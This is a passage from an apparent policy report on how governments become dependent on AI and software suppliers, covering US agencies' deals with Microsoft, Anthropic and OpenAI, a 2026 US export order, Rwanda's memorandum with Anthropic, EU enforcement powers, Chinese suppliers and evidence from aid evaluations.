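American procurement law generally requires agencies to hold open competitions and bars them from taking gifts from contractors. But agencies can accept free services if both sides agree in writing that nobody will be paid for them. Microsoft said it had such agreements for its consultants, but it treated the G5 upgrades as "a 100% discount" on existing contracts.

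James Nagle, a lawyer and former Army contracting official, thought the upgrades might still have broken the rule on gifts. He compared them to a carmaker lending an agency a fleet for a year in the hope of selling it the cars. Nagle said he knew of no earlier case that had applied the rule this way. Christopher Sagers, a professor of antitrust law, said Microsoft might have engaged in "exclusionary conduct" by making its product hard to remove before rivals had a chance to compete. ProPublica reported no ruling that Microsoft had broken the law.

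Microsoft first told ProPublica that the White House had reviewed the offer for antitrust problems at the company's request. Tim Wu, then President Biden's adviser on competition, had taken the call from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Wu said he had made clear that nobody in the White House could approve such a thing. Microsoft then withdrew its statement, saying the conversation had been informal and that it had never asked for formal approval.

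Microsoft replied that its "sole goal" in making the offer had been to meet an urgent government request. Steve Faehl, who leads security for its federal business, said the company had no guarantee that anyone would buy the licences afterwards and that agencies were free to use other suppliers. In his view, customers kept the upgrades because they worked well.

Faehl may be right about some of those customers. Outsiders can't tell from a renewal whether a customer stayed because the product was good or because leaving was too expensive. An open competition at the end of the free year would have helped show which, but Microsoft's former sales leaders said the offer made such competitions less likely. The agencies got better security tools sooner than they otherwise would have, when they badly needed them, but they also became more dependent on a company whose own lapses had contributed to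 that need.

In 2024 Microsoft similarly offered rural hospitals a free year of its advanced security tools. The following year one of the original sources told ProPublica that rivals were still shut out of federal contracts. He cited a document from the Defense Department's IT agency describing an "exception to fair opportunity", meaning that other suppliers would not get the usual chance to compete.

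### Why AI may be easier to leave

Microsoft added its upgrades to software that federal employees already used all day, whereas several companies sell roughly similar chatbots. Staff at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) got ChatGPT in 2025 and Claude a couple of months later, according to FedScoop's *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide*. People who use two assistants side by side will notice if one gets worse or more expensive.

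The new pricing makes this arrangement cheap to keep. OpenAI charges no licence fee and sets no minimum, so an agency can keep an unused account for free and use it if Anthropic raises its prices. Neither deal requires a customer to stay. This is the best argument that the 2026 offers lock agencies in less than Microsoft's did. It applies especially to OpenAI's waived licence fee, which might otherwise look like the most suspicious part of the deal.

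Competition also limits prices. The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen quickly, and in the worked example the supplier can charge only up to $200 more than a rival. If both start at the same price and the rival cuts its annual price by $300 per user, the supplier has to cut its own by at least $100 to keep the department. The department still pays more than it would elsewhere, but less than it did before.

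Switching models is often technically easy, too. Many providers accept requests in similar formats, so a programmer can sometimes replace the model behind a simple application in an afternoon. Agencies can also buy Claude through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, which offer other companies' models. This would make it easier for an agency to switch from Anthropic to another developer, but it might become more dependent on the cloud provider.

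Open-weight models give governments another way to avoid depending on a developer. Once an agency has downloaded a copy, the developer can't raise its price or switch it off. To run it, the agency needs computers and skilled staff, or a hosting company it can replace. American agencies could lose part of this option under a contract clause proposed by GSA. In August 2026, Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected that the clause might exclude open-source AI, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

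Buying rules can also concentrate demand on one supplier, even when no technical barrier prevents switching. California made Claude the first AI assistant on its new central purchasing portal, which the California Department of Technology's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026) presents as a way to avoid long procurement processes. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives California Government a Discount on Claude* relays a prediction that many departments will switch their usage to the new contract. That would be a sensible choice for each department, but it would leave rivals with fewer customers to compete for.

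### What happened when agencies had to switch

In 2026 a political dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over how the military could use Claude tested how easily federal agencies could do without one supplier. On 27 February President Trump ordered the whole government to stop working with the company. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) predicted that agencies would scramble to unwind major projects and pilots.

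HHS disabled Claude within days, telling employees by email that they could no longer log in "as of today". An employee of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which is part of HHS, told NOTUS that the decision would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts" (*HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude*). The Treasury and the State Department also confirmed that they were phasing Claude out, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026), and GSA removed it from its purchasing schedule and its shared AI platform.

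The ban didn't last long enough to show what a complete switch to another supplier would cost. A court blocked it on 26 March, and GSA announced on 3 April that it was restoring Anthropic's products, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Meanwhile, the FDA had begun moving Elsa, a chatbot it was already using, from Claude to Google's Gemini, so at least one public body had another supplier available.

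HHS as a whole went back to Claude, and in October it had to decide what to do when the $1 price ended. It announced it would award Anthropic a contract without open competition, for "limited continuity of services". FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026) reports the department's argument that only Claude could meet its needs. Those needs included chat, drafting, summarising and data analysis, which most AI assistants can do.

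Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, read the notice as an apparent admission that HHS depended on Claude. She said that if switching had become too expensive or too much trouble, the department had negotiated badly despite many warnings. She had made a similar criticism of Microsoft's offer two years earlier, telling ProPublica that free services let the government bypass competition and lock itself in.

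A milder explanation is that HHS may just have started planning too late for the competition among several suppliers that, by its own account, the award was meant to bridge to. Large purchases take months, but agencies usually know from the start when a discount will end. The effect on the department's bargaining position is similar, though, because Anthropic knew in October that HHS wanted to keep Claude and had nothing ready to replace it.

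Anthropic announced its 40% discount a week after the notice, with no minimum purchase, so it did not use that position to demand its full list price. HHS also planned a competition despite its dependence on Claude. When the bids come in, the department should be able to compare the price of keeping Claude with the price of switching. It could have asked for those prices before it gave Claude to its entire workforce.

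## What changes when the firm answers to another state?

American agencies and their AI suppliers share a legal system. When President Trump ordered the government to stop working with Anthropic in February 2026, a court blocked the order within a month. A foreign health ministry that lost its helpline because of a decision in Washington would find it much harder to get a hearing. Its supplier has to obey US export controls and security orders, even when they conflict with its promises abroad. The ministry's own government often has only a non-binding memorandum, and the company may have no staff, servers or money within the jurisdiction of local courts.

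### The order of June 2026

On Friday 12 June 2026, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington and 11:21 p.m. in Kigali, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its own account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models remained available.

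Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter cited national security without giving details. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak. It had watched a demonstration that found a few minor, known software flaws, and it said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. This account comes from the company with the most to lose from the order, but the government had published neither the order nor its reasons.

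Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies a 2018 export-control act as the directive's likely legal basis. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence. The department had fairly often sent such letters about chips bound for particular customers in China, but had never used one to bar the whole world from a product.

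The department restored access in stages, starting with Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, Fortune (2026) reported. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, Sobhan (2026) notes in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, although some commentators had suspected that the administration was singling out Anthropic, with which it had already quarrelled. Other developers' customers should therefore expect similar trouble.

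Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. According to Anthropic, the order made no exception for the institute's staff.

A ministry whose helpline ran on Fable 5 would have had to close the helpline or switch to another model for nearly three weeks because of a flaw that had nothing to do with patients. Its nurses' ratings of Fable's answers wouldn't have applied to the replacement. A sensible precaution would be to keep a second model tested and ready, preferably one from a developer in a different country.

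US authorities may also be able to demand the patients' records. Anthropic requires customer data for Fable to be kept for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, US authorities with a valid warrant can demand data that an American provider controls, even if it is stored abroad.

### OpenAI for Countries

OpenAI has made its ties to Washington part of what it offers. In May 2025 it launched OpenAI for Countries as a branch of Stargate, its programme of large data centres with Oracle and SoftBank. It said it would work "in coordination with the US government" (OpenAI, 2025) and hoped to begin with ten countries or regions.

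OpenAI would help a partner country build a data centre within its borders, which the company says would support the sovereignty of the country's data. Its citizens would get a version of ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture, for uses such as health care and education. OpenAI and local investors would set up a fund for start-ups. Donors fund tied aid, but here the partner would invest its own money in expanding Stargate and so, in OpenAI's words, in "continued US-led AI leadership".

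Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) pointed out a commercial motive: OpenAI needs customers abroad for its enormous investments to pay off. OpenAI also argued that the programme would help America counter China's influence. Both motives are compatible with a good service, but a partner government may share neither.

Ten days after the launch, OpenAI published a short paper on the programme's security. One of its three guiding principles is to keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America, so a partner's data centre is meant to have lower priority. OpenAI was also talking to the US bodies that oversee export controls to make sure its partnerships complied.

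The safety help in the programme mostly protects OpenAI's models. The paper covers physical security, insider threats and supply chains, and nobody may access the company's models or systems without its direct approval. OpenAI will assess the risks before each new deployment, and it warns that some advanced models may be too risky for certain settings. This caution is prudent, since a thief could do a lot of harm with a stolen model. But a country could help pay for a data centre and then learn that OpenAI won't run its best model there. The paper includes no way for the country to appeal and no training in how to assess such risks itself.

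OpenAI also limits how much a national version of ChatGPT can differ from the standard one. It has been piloting a version for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) says localisation may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If local law requires the model to leave something out, the model has to tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. These rules would hinder a government that wanted a chatbot to repeat its propaganda. They also make an American company the judge of what counts as balanced in another country. A health ministry that wanted the national version to follow its own treatment guidelines might have to ask whether that counted as localisation or a change of substance.

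In January 2026 the programme, which George Osborne, a former British finance minister, runs for OpenAI, expanded into health, disaster response, cybersecurity and other fields. *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026) lists the first education partners as Estonia, the United Arab Emirates, Greece, Jordan, Slovakia, Kazakhstan, Trinidad and Tobago, and an Italian university body. OpenAI had launched the programme to spread "democratic AI", but the Emirates are a federation of hereditary monarchies. Their inclusion suggests that democracy was not a condition of entry, though a chatbot for schools may do good under any kind of government.

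#### Which governments OpenAI prefers

OpenAI set out a stricter rule for national security and law enforcement in July 2026. It gives priority to "partners who share our values", and singles out the United States as its home jurisdiction and the main source of the rules that hold it to account. The company also expects to give priority to key American allies, but being an ally isn't enough, and it will also consider democratic governance, human rights, oversight and the risks of the particular use. Where an important ally falls short as a democracy, "strategic alignment may matter" but shouldn't settle the question alone. If a partner keeps departing from the principles, OpenAI may narrow, suspend or end the partnership.

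The principles also protect people who have no say in their government's contracts by ruling out support for mass domestic surveillance. But governments planning their defences can't easily apply the criteria in advance, because OpenAI weighs them case by case and expects their meaning to emerge from precedents, as in common law. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) names Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Poland and the Netherlands as early partners in a cyber-defence programme, along with EU institutions. All eight countries are US allies, but a hospital in Rwanda faces the same ransomware as one in Poland.

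### Rwanda's agreement with Anthropic

In February 2026 Rwanda signed a three-year memorandum with Anthropic, the company's first with an African government to cover several sectors. It grew out of a November 2025 education deal with ALX, an African technology training company. ALX had used Claude to build Chidi, a tutor that asks students questions instead of giving them the answers.

Under the education deal, up to 2,000 educators and a select group of civil servants would take ALX's course on using AI at work. Graduates would then get a year's access to Claude. Rwanda's Ministry of Education says in *ALX, Anthropic, and The Government of Rwanda Launch Landmark AI Learning Initiative* that Anthropic covers the cost of using its models, ALX covers the training, and the government makes no financial commitment. The government contributes policy guidance, institutional support and access to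 schools.

All three partners also sit on a working group that will write up the pilot to inform Rwanda's national policy on AI in education. Anthropic is therefore helping to produce the evidence on which Rwanda will decide how much AI its schools should use.

The February memorandum added health and government software. Anthropic said it would support the health ministry's plan to eliminate cervical cancer and its work on malaria and maternal deaths. Government developers would get Claude and Claude Code, with hands-on training and API credits. The memorandum has little safety content compared with Britain's or Singapore's agreements. Anthropic provides guidance on responsible deployment, but neither side's announcement mentions testing models or training a regulator.

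Rwanda had clear reasons to accept. Its technology minister, Paula Ingabire, wanted AI that could work at national scale while staying "grounded in our local context and priorities", according to the Ministry of ICT and Innovation's *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*. The education minister, Joseph Nsengimana, hoped Chidi would free up teachers' time. He promised to judge the pilot by measurable improvements and expand only what worked.

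#### Is the dependence binding?

Javaid Iqbal Sofi, a policy researcher at Virginia Tech, makes the best-developed criticism in *Anthropic is Becoming the Backbone of Rwanda's Government. But Who is Accountable?* (2026). He argues that the memorandum is non-binding but "the infrastructure it sets in motion is not". Developers learn on Claude Code, and the health ministry designs its work around Claude. Each decision looks reasonable, but together they leave a private company supporting three sensitive parts of public life before anyone has defined its obligations. Sofi asks who would be accountable, and who could renegotiate, if Anthropic retired a model, raised its prices or changed how it handled data.

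Sofi calls Rwanda's government one of the most deliberate in East Africa about technology, and is careful not to portray the country as a victim. He thinks the government made a calculated bet that an early partnership would attract more investment, and he expects real benefits. But he objects that nobody outside the two parties had to review the terms. When a drug company runs a trial with a health ministry, an ethics board protects the patients, who are not parties to the contract. Sofi wants disclosure requirements, standard terms on prices and the retirement of models, and some outside review, and he thinks the African Union could build these into its existing work on AI.

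Sofi's essay is better read as a forecast, because he published it in March 2026, a month after the signing, when dependence had had little time to form. His claim that the health ministry was already designing its work around Claude also goes further than the official announcements, which only promised support.

The forecast is more convincing for some parts of the agreement than for others. If Anthropic stopped paying for 2,000 Claude Pro licences, Rwanda could buy them for $480,000 a year at the 2025 American price of $20 a month. Sofi puts the government's Digital Acceleration Project at $200 million, so the expense would be a burden but wouldn't lock Rwanda in. Developers who stop using Claude Code keep the software they wrote with it. A clinic tool that sends each patient's symptoms to Claude is much harder to move to another provider, for the reasons that apply to any locked-in customer,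 and mistakes during the move could injure people.

Because the arrangement has no binding terms, Rwanda can end it whenever it likes, which a long contract might prevent. But Rwanda also has no claim on Anthropic if the credits stop, and a ministry that pays nothing is in a weak position to demand six months' notice.

The dangers Sofi listed came from the company's own decisions. Three months later, the export-control order added another, which Anthropic couldn't have prevented even with a binding promise to Rwanda. The order is the strongest evidence so far for Sofi's view, although it affected only two models and ended quickly.

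#### What has happened since

Rwanda approved a National Artificial Intelligence Agency in June 2026 (Whitehead, 2026, *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency*) and became the first African country with an institution devoted to AI. The agency could become the informed reviewer that Sofi found missing, but it would need people who can test a model, and the memorandum includes no commitment to train any.

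ALX, Anthropic and the government reported on the education partnership's first year on 30 November (Whitehead, 2026, *ALX, Anthropic and Rwanda Report First-Year Results of AI Learning Partnership*). All three have reasons to want good news, so their results can't replace an outside evaluation. The project's earliest figures, published in November 2025, measured popularity. Anthropic counted over 1,100 conversations and nearly 4,000 learning sessions soon after Chidi's launch, and said nine in ten users were happy with it. But students can enjoy a tutor without learning more from it. Meeting Nsengimana's standard would require comparing the results of classes that used Chidi with those of similar classes that didn't.

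The November report was about teaching and doesn't cover what the health ministry has received. A useful sign of dependence will be what the first graduates do when their free year of Claude ends.

### What legal power gets the European Union

The European Union has legal power over AI firms that Rwanda lacks. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can demand documents from developers of the most powerful models, commission independent evaluations that include the source code, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. In serious cases it can ask for a model to be withdrawn. A developer outside Europe must appoint a representative there, and blocking an evaluation is itself an offence, a lawyer told The Next Web.

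These powers took effect only on 2 August 2026, which explains some of the office's reported difficulty in getting access. In the spring, firms could still refuse its requests. OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model with cyber capabilities. Anthropic held four or five meetings about Mythos but did not hand it over, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. It also declined an invitation to discuss the model with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because of the short notice, according to IAPP. The Commission responded that it would ensure access from August if necessary, and in June Anthropic agreed to share the model. In the same month, Washington barred all foreigners from Mythos 5.

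The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is now testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This is progress, but The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration ENISA received, so outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards are on. The AI Office has legal power over models but few staff to examine them. It began enforcement with 36 people and prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication.

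American politics limits these powers too. After the European Commission fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs. A regulator that fined an American AI developer would have to consider whether the US government might retaliate against European carmakers.

A smaller country couldn't get the same results by copying the law. Suppose a developer earns $40 billion a year worldwide, $8 billion of it in the EU and $2 million in Rwanda. A 3% fine would be $1.2 billion. In Europe the developer would pay it and stay. In Rwanda the fine would equal 600 years of revenue, so the developer would leave, and the government's real threat would be worth about $2 million a year. (The figures are invented, but any small market has this problem.)

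Small states do have other things to offer. Singapore can offer its languages and testers. Rwanda's partners describe it as the "launch hub and model for future deployments", so a public failure there would hurt Anthropic more than losing the Rwandan market would. Nyambura reports in *Kenya signs AI deal with Claude to boost public-sector skills* that Kenya has signed a joint declaration with Anthropic on skills, research, safety and public services. If Rwanda and Kenya both asked for the same notice period before any service ended, Anthropic would find it harder to refuse than if either asked alone.

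### Chinese suppliers

Chinese companies have supplied public technology in poorer countries for longer. According to Sofi, Huawei built roughly 70% of Africa's 4G network, and governments that later want to switch find it prohibitively expensive. Britain set up a centre to examine Huawei's equipment, but a small state would struggle to do the same.

Huawei's best-known offer to governments is the "safe city", which combines surveillance cameras, communications networks and police command centres. Jonathan Hillman and Maesea McCalpin of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counted 73 such agreements in 52 countries in *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"* (2019). They found that the company's claims about reducing crime were hard to verify and in some cases seemed exaggerated.

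The Wall Street Journal reported the same year that Huawei employees had helped security officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents. In Uganda, they reportedly helped officials get into the encrypted messages of Bobi Wine, a musician and opposition politician. Huawei denied the allegations. The newspaper found no evidence that the spying served Beijing or that Huawei's executives in China knew about it. If its account is right, the technicians were helping the client with its problem, as staff on loan usually do. The danger to citizens here came from their own governments, whereas critics of Chinese technology mostly worry about the supplier's government.

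China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations, including companies, to support state intelligence work. Governments that buy from Chinese firms can still be affected by US policy, because the United States has restricted exports to Huawei since 2019 and to the AI developer Zhipu since January 2025.

Zhipu offers to help governments build their own national AI systems. In June 2025 OpenAI accused Zhipu of trying to lock Chinese systems and standards into emerging markets before American or European rivals could enter. OpenAI is one of those rivals, and the same description would fit its own program, OpenAI for Countries, fairly well, with American systems and standards in place of Chinese ones.

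Alibaba brought its City Brain traffic system to Kuala Lumpur in 2018, and it now lets anyone download many of its Qwen models. AI Singapore, a national research programme, built a model for South-East Asian languages on one of them in 2025. A health ministry that had downloaded Qwen could have kept its helpline running despite any order from Washington or Beijing. The download would not come with engineers, misuse monitoring or accident warnings, so the ministry's own staff would have to do all the safety work.

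## What have evaluations of foreign technical assistance found?

A ministry that ran its helpline on a downloaded model would need staff who could test it. Aid agencies have spent decades trying to help governments build similar skills in taxation, budgeting, justice and other areas. Their evaluators have learned a lot about how this help fails, but much less about how long any gains last.

### How to judge the help

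If a firm trains 40 of the ministry's officials to test the helpline, an evaluator could ask four questions about the training, each harder to answer than the last.

| Question | Evidence in the helpline's case | When it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Did the firm deliver the training? | 40 officials attended | The same day |
| Did the ministry use it? | Officials tested the next model update before patients met it | After some months |
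| Does the ministry do its job better? | Fewer dangerous answers reach patients | After a year or so |
| Does the gain last? | Officials still test updates well without the trainers | After several years |

Agencies often publish how many people they trained, but these totals don't show how many learned to do something new. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, reports that its tax programmes trained more than 22,000 officials in 2025. The Global Evaluation Initiative teaches governments how to measure results, yet its own *Progress Report* (2025) counts attendance too, with more than 20,700 people at 195 training sessions since 2021.

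Showing that a course improved a ministry's performance is harder, because performance changes for many reasons. If the helpline's rate of dangerous answers fell from 2% to 1% in the year after the course, the cause might be the officials' testing or a better model from the supplier. To tell which, an evaluator would want to compare the ministry with a similar one that got the new model without the course, and there may not be one.

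By the time anyone could check whether a gain has lasted, the project's budget has usually closed, and its managers and many of the people they trained have moved on. If a fifth of the 40 officials leave each year, about 20 remain after three years and 13 after five, though the attendance figure still includes all 40. The ministry keeps the skill only if the officials who leave have taught their successors.

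Schools in India show how much these measures can differ. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) describes a 1996 survey of rural schools in several states, in which researchers found 48% of teachers absent. In 2001 the government launched a national programme, drawing partly on foreign experts, that paid for buildings, more teachers and more training. Enrolment rose, and many people called the programme a success. When the researchers returned in 2008, their preliminary figure for teacher absence was again 48%. Separate tests found no systematic improvement in basic reading and arithmetic. The rise in enrolment had some value, but a donor who counted only classrooms and training days would have missed the main problem.

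### Three decades of evaluations

The best-known criticism of technical assistance came from within the aid business, in *Rethinking technical cooperation* (Berg, 1993), a study of Africa for the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). Berg concluded that foreign experts often got the immediate job done but built little lasting local capacity, and was especially critical of the usual arrangement, in which a foreign expert works beside a local "counterpart" who is supposed to take over.

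That arrangement might fail if the expert's employer judges her by the work she finishes. If she has a budget due on Friday, she can write it herself in two days or teach her counterpart to write it in two months, so she will write it herself. *Institution Building as a Development Assistance Method*, a literature review for Sweden's aid agency, Sida, also found that aid agencies seemed less effective at building institutions than at other work. It attributed this partly to the difficulty of the task, which is also more political than people tend to recognise. UNDP later said that Berg's book had helped to start a debate about whether aid worked.

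The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which trains and advises finance ministries and central banks, received a more positive evaluation. Its Independent Evaluation Office studied this work from 2012 to 2020 and found it "relevant, valued, and effective", according to the office's *IEO Releases Evaluation of IMF Capacity Development* (2022). The evaluators used the IMF's own data on project results, earlier evaluations and country case studies. Together, they thought, these strongly suggested that the help had strengthened institutions and skills in many different kinds of country.

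The IMF may do better than the agencies Berg criticised because it sticks mostly to subjects it knows, employs its experts directly, and has specialists at headquarters check their work in the field. But the favourable verdict rests more on the early questions in the table than on the later ones. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Summary of Key Findings* reports that the IMF did not systematically assess its help's overall effectiveness for a country or its longer-term impact. Much of the praise came from recipients and donors, whose opinions are useful but who have reasons to avoid criticism. Some recipients wanted more follow-up, including after a project had formally ended, when an evaluator would most want to know what was still working.

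Results were weaker in fragile and war-damaged states. In the three the evaluators studied, most of the work achieved little in the short term, though there were some major successes. In one, the IMF had sent more help than the government could absorb.

The evaluators also found a tension between the IMF's roles as adviser and lender, similar to one at AI firms. The IMF sometimes turns its advisers' recommendations into loan conditions, which can produce unrealistic timetables and undermine the government's trust in the advisers. An official may not want to tell an expert that the tax office is in chaos if the expert's colleagues are deciding whether to release the next payment. The IMF's *Statement by the Managing Director* (2022) broadly supported the evaluators' report.

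The World Bank has even less evidence about its advice to governments. World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2025* (2025) reports that the Bank had no framework for evaluating such work. Development banks have agreed standards for evaluating their other public and private projects, but had none for technical assistance. In August 2025 the Bank's evaluators planned to search existing evaluations for signs that governments had used its advice, without new interviews or case studies. This method is inexpensive, but it can't find effects that nobody recorded at the time.

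The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that works with private companies and advises governments on dealing with them, has been more systematic. Since 2008 it has evaluated all its own completed advisory projects with clients, and each year the World Bank Group's evaluators check a random sample of 51% of these self-evaluations. No AI developer is known to do anything similar for the training it gives officials.

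### Looking like a good institution

Pritchett and colleagues think donors do harm when they reward a ministry for things like passing a model law or adopting an approved organisation chart, because a ministry that works badly can then win money and respect by looking like one that works well. The researchers call this copying of an institution's form without its function *isomorphic mimicry*. Donors encourage it because they find inputs and paperwork much easier to measure than results.

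One of their cases is Mozambique, which rebuilt its system for managing public money after its civil war, revising its laws and installing an advanced information system. It scored higher on the donors' scorecard than every other African country except South Africa and Mauritius. Its budget documents were exemplary, but it was hard to find out what happened to the money afterwards. Internal controls had gaps, and the offices that delivered services reported badly or not at all. On average, the country scored a B for changes to its laws and procedures and a C for what officials did in practice.

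A gap of one grade is small, and money flowed through the new system faster than before. It is more worrying that officials found the new rules impressive but badly suited to their work, and said nobody had ever asked them what kind of system they needed. A starker example is a courthouse in the Solomon Islands that an international mission built for millions of dollars. The courts used it twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases kept growing.

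Pritchett and colleagues also estimate how slowly weak states improve. On one scale, they give Somalia 1 and Singapore 10. Myanmar scored 2.5 in 2008, 60 years after independence. Even if it had started at Somalia's level, it had gained only 1.5 points, or 0.025 a year. At that pace, it would need another 300 years to reach Singapore's score. For the 15 weakest countries, the average time needed across three such scales is 672 years.

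These numbers are rough because they come from subjective ratings and depend on countries continuing at the same average pace. They also don't isolate the effect of aid, since a country that made no progress with help might have gone backwards without it. Still, they make it hard to believe that a three-year project will turn a weak ministry into a strong one. Donors who expect this often ask a new institution to do too much too early, which Pritchett and colleagues call *premature load bearing*. A new AI safety institute with six employees would be in this position if its government told it to assess every model that any department wanted to buy.

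They accept that some solutions, such as vaccines, work in every country without being reinvented. Some of what AI firms know is similar. For example, cutting a test environment off from the internet is the same job in Kigali as in San Francisco. A risk-governance framework is less like this, because a ministry could copy and publish one without employing anyone who can run a test. One way to check whether a framework is being used is to ask when it last delayed a launch.

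### What tied aid costs

Donors have long tied aid to find customers for their own companies. Tying raises the cost of a project by 15 to 30%, according to an estimate that aid agencies and campaigners have repeated for more than 30 years. The estimate comes from a 1991 review by the economist Catrinus Jepma of studies published between 1960 and 1990.

Researchers usually estimate the cost of tying by comparing the price of a tied purchase with what the recipient would have paid elsewhere. If a donor insists on its own country's water pump at $120,000 and an equally good one costs $100,000 on the open market, tying has added 20%. *The Cost of Aid Tying to Ghana* compared prices for Ghana's imports in this way and found a significant mark-up. It is hard to determine what counts as equally good, and whether the government would have bought the expensive pump anyway. Clay, Geddes and colleagues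 (2008), in *The Developmental Effectiveness of Untied Aid*, note that Jepma regarded such estimates as rough approximations. They treat his range as a lower limit because some of the studies he reviewed found much higher costs.

Later research mostly supports Jepma's findings. Mark-ups are often above 20%, though one study that asked project managers for estimates got 5 to 25%. At Jepma's rates, $1 million of tied aid buys what $770,000 to $870,000 would buy in an open market. The mark-up tends to be larger for one-off purchases and more advanced technology, and possibly for technical assistance. A government buying AI with tied aid could face a higher mark-up for all three reasons.

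A ministry can use free AI credits only on one firm's products, but it pays no mark-up while the gift lasts. Like aid, though, the credits influence what a government asks for. Clay and colleagues report that recipients learn to request aid for whatever donors are willing to finance. If a firm offers a free chatbot and nobody offers free nurses, a health minister may well ask for the chatbot whether or not her country needs one.

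#### What the donors' agreement achieved

In OECD's *DAC Recommendation on Untying Official Development Assistance* (2001), the main donor countries agreed to untie most of their aid to the poorest countries. They later extended the agreement to some other countries. The untied share of bilateral aid rose from 46% in 1999–2001 to 82% in 2008, according to OECD's *Untying Aid*. Clay and colleagues compared 22 donors and concluded that the agreement had been an important influence, although Norway, Denmark and Switzerland had untied most of their aid before it took effect.

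Progress has since stalled. *Aid off course*, a critical report on aid reform, finds that donors tied 16% to 19% of such aid in most years from 2010 to 2023, and that the United States tied far more than other large donors. A smaller share of the aid covered by the agreement is tied, with 91.5% formally untied in 2020.

Formally untied aid still often goes to the donor's own companies. In 2019–20 these companies won about a third of the contracts covered by the agreement but about half of the money, so their average contract was about twice as large as other companies'. *Development, Untied* (2018), by Eurodad, a network of campaign groups, found that at least 90% of the money that the United States, Australia and Britain reported in 2016 went to their own firms. Some of these firms may have made the best bid, while others probably benefited from knowing the donor's forms, language and staff.

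The agreement excludes free-standing technical co-operation, meaning advice and training that aren't part of an investment project, partly because donors wanted to keep their own nationals involved. The rule therefore never covered the kind of aid that most resembles an AI firm's help.

Clay and colleagues found that by 2008 hardly any systematic research had examined whether untying aid helped the recipients. The main exception was research on food aid, which found that buying food locally cost about 40% less than shipping it from the donor, and buying it in the region cost about 30% less.

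Donors can avoid the problem by letting the recipient decide how to spend the money. OECD's *Comparing across donors* calls this the most effective means of untying aid. OpenAI and Microsoft did something similar when they helped fund the British institute's Alignment Project.

### A hospital in Lesotho

Advice can cost a country far more than the adviser's fee. In 2009 Lesotho signed a contract with a private consortium to build and run a new hospital that would replace the main public hospital in the capital, Maseru. The IFC advised the government on the partnership, which was the first of its kind in a low-income country.

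Five years later, Oxfam and a Lesotho consumer group published a damning report, *A Dangerous Diversion* (2014). Payments to the consortium, led by the South African company Netcare, were taking 51% of the country's health budget, according to The Guardian's *Half of Lesotho health budget goes to private consortium for one hospital* (2014). The contract was to run for 18 years. Three-quarters of the population lived in rural areas, where a quarter of people needed more than three hours to reach any health facility. openDemocracy's *The World Bank, the PFI hospital* reported that the World Bank had promised a hospital that would cost no more than the old one, and that the private partner was earning 25% returns.

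Oxfam, citing research the IFC had commissioned, said that the new hospital cost three times as much as the old one in real terms. Suppose the new hospital took 51 of every 100 maloti, Lesotho's currency, in the health budget. The old one would have taken 17, and with all other spending unchanged, that would have been 17 of 66, or about 26%. The main hospital in a country of two million people would take a large share of the budget anyway, which makes the 51% slightly less striking. But the extra 34 maloti, twice what the old hospital cost, were not available for rural clinics.

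The IFC replied that care had improved at the hospital, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary of the Guardian's article. That may well be true without contradicting Oxfam, because patients in Maseru could get better treatment while people in the mountains went without. Evaluating only the hospital would then make the project look like a success. The Bank's president, Jim Kim, said he was looking carefully at the deal and at whether the Bank had the right mix of public and private provision. HuffPost's *Bankrupting a Nation* pointed out that the Bank itself had advised Lesotho to concentrate on rural areas. The government took over the hospital in 2021, years before the contract was due to end.

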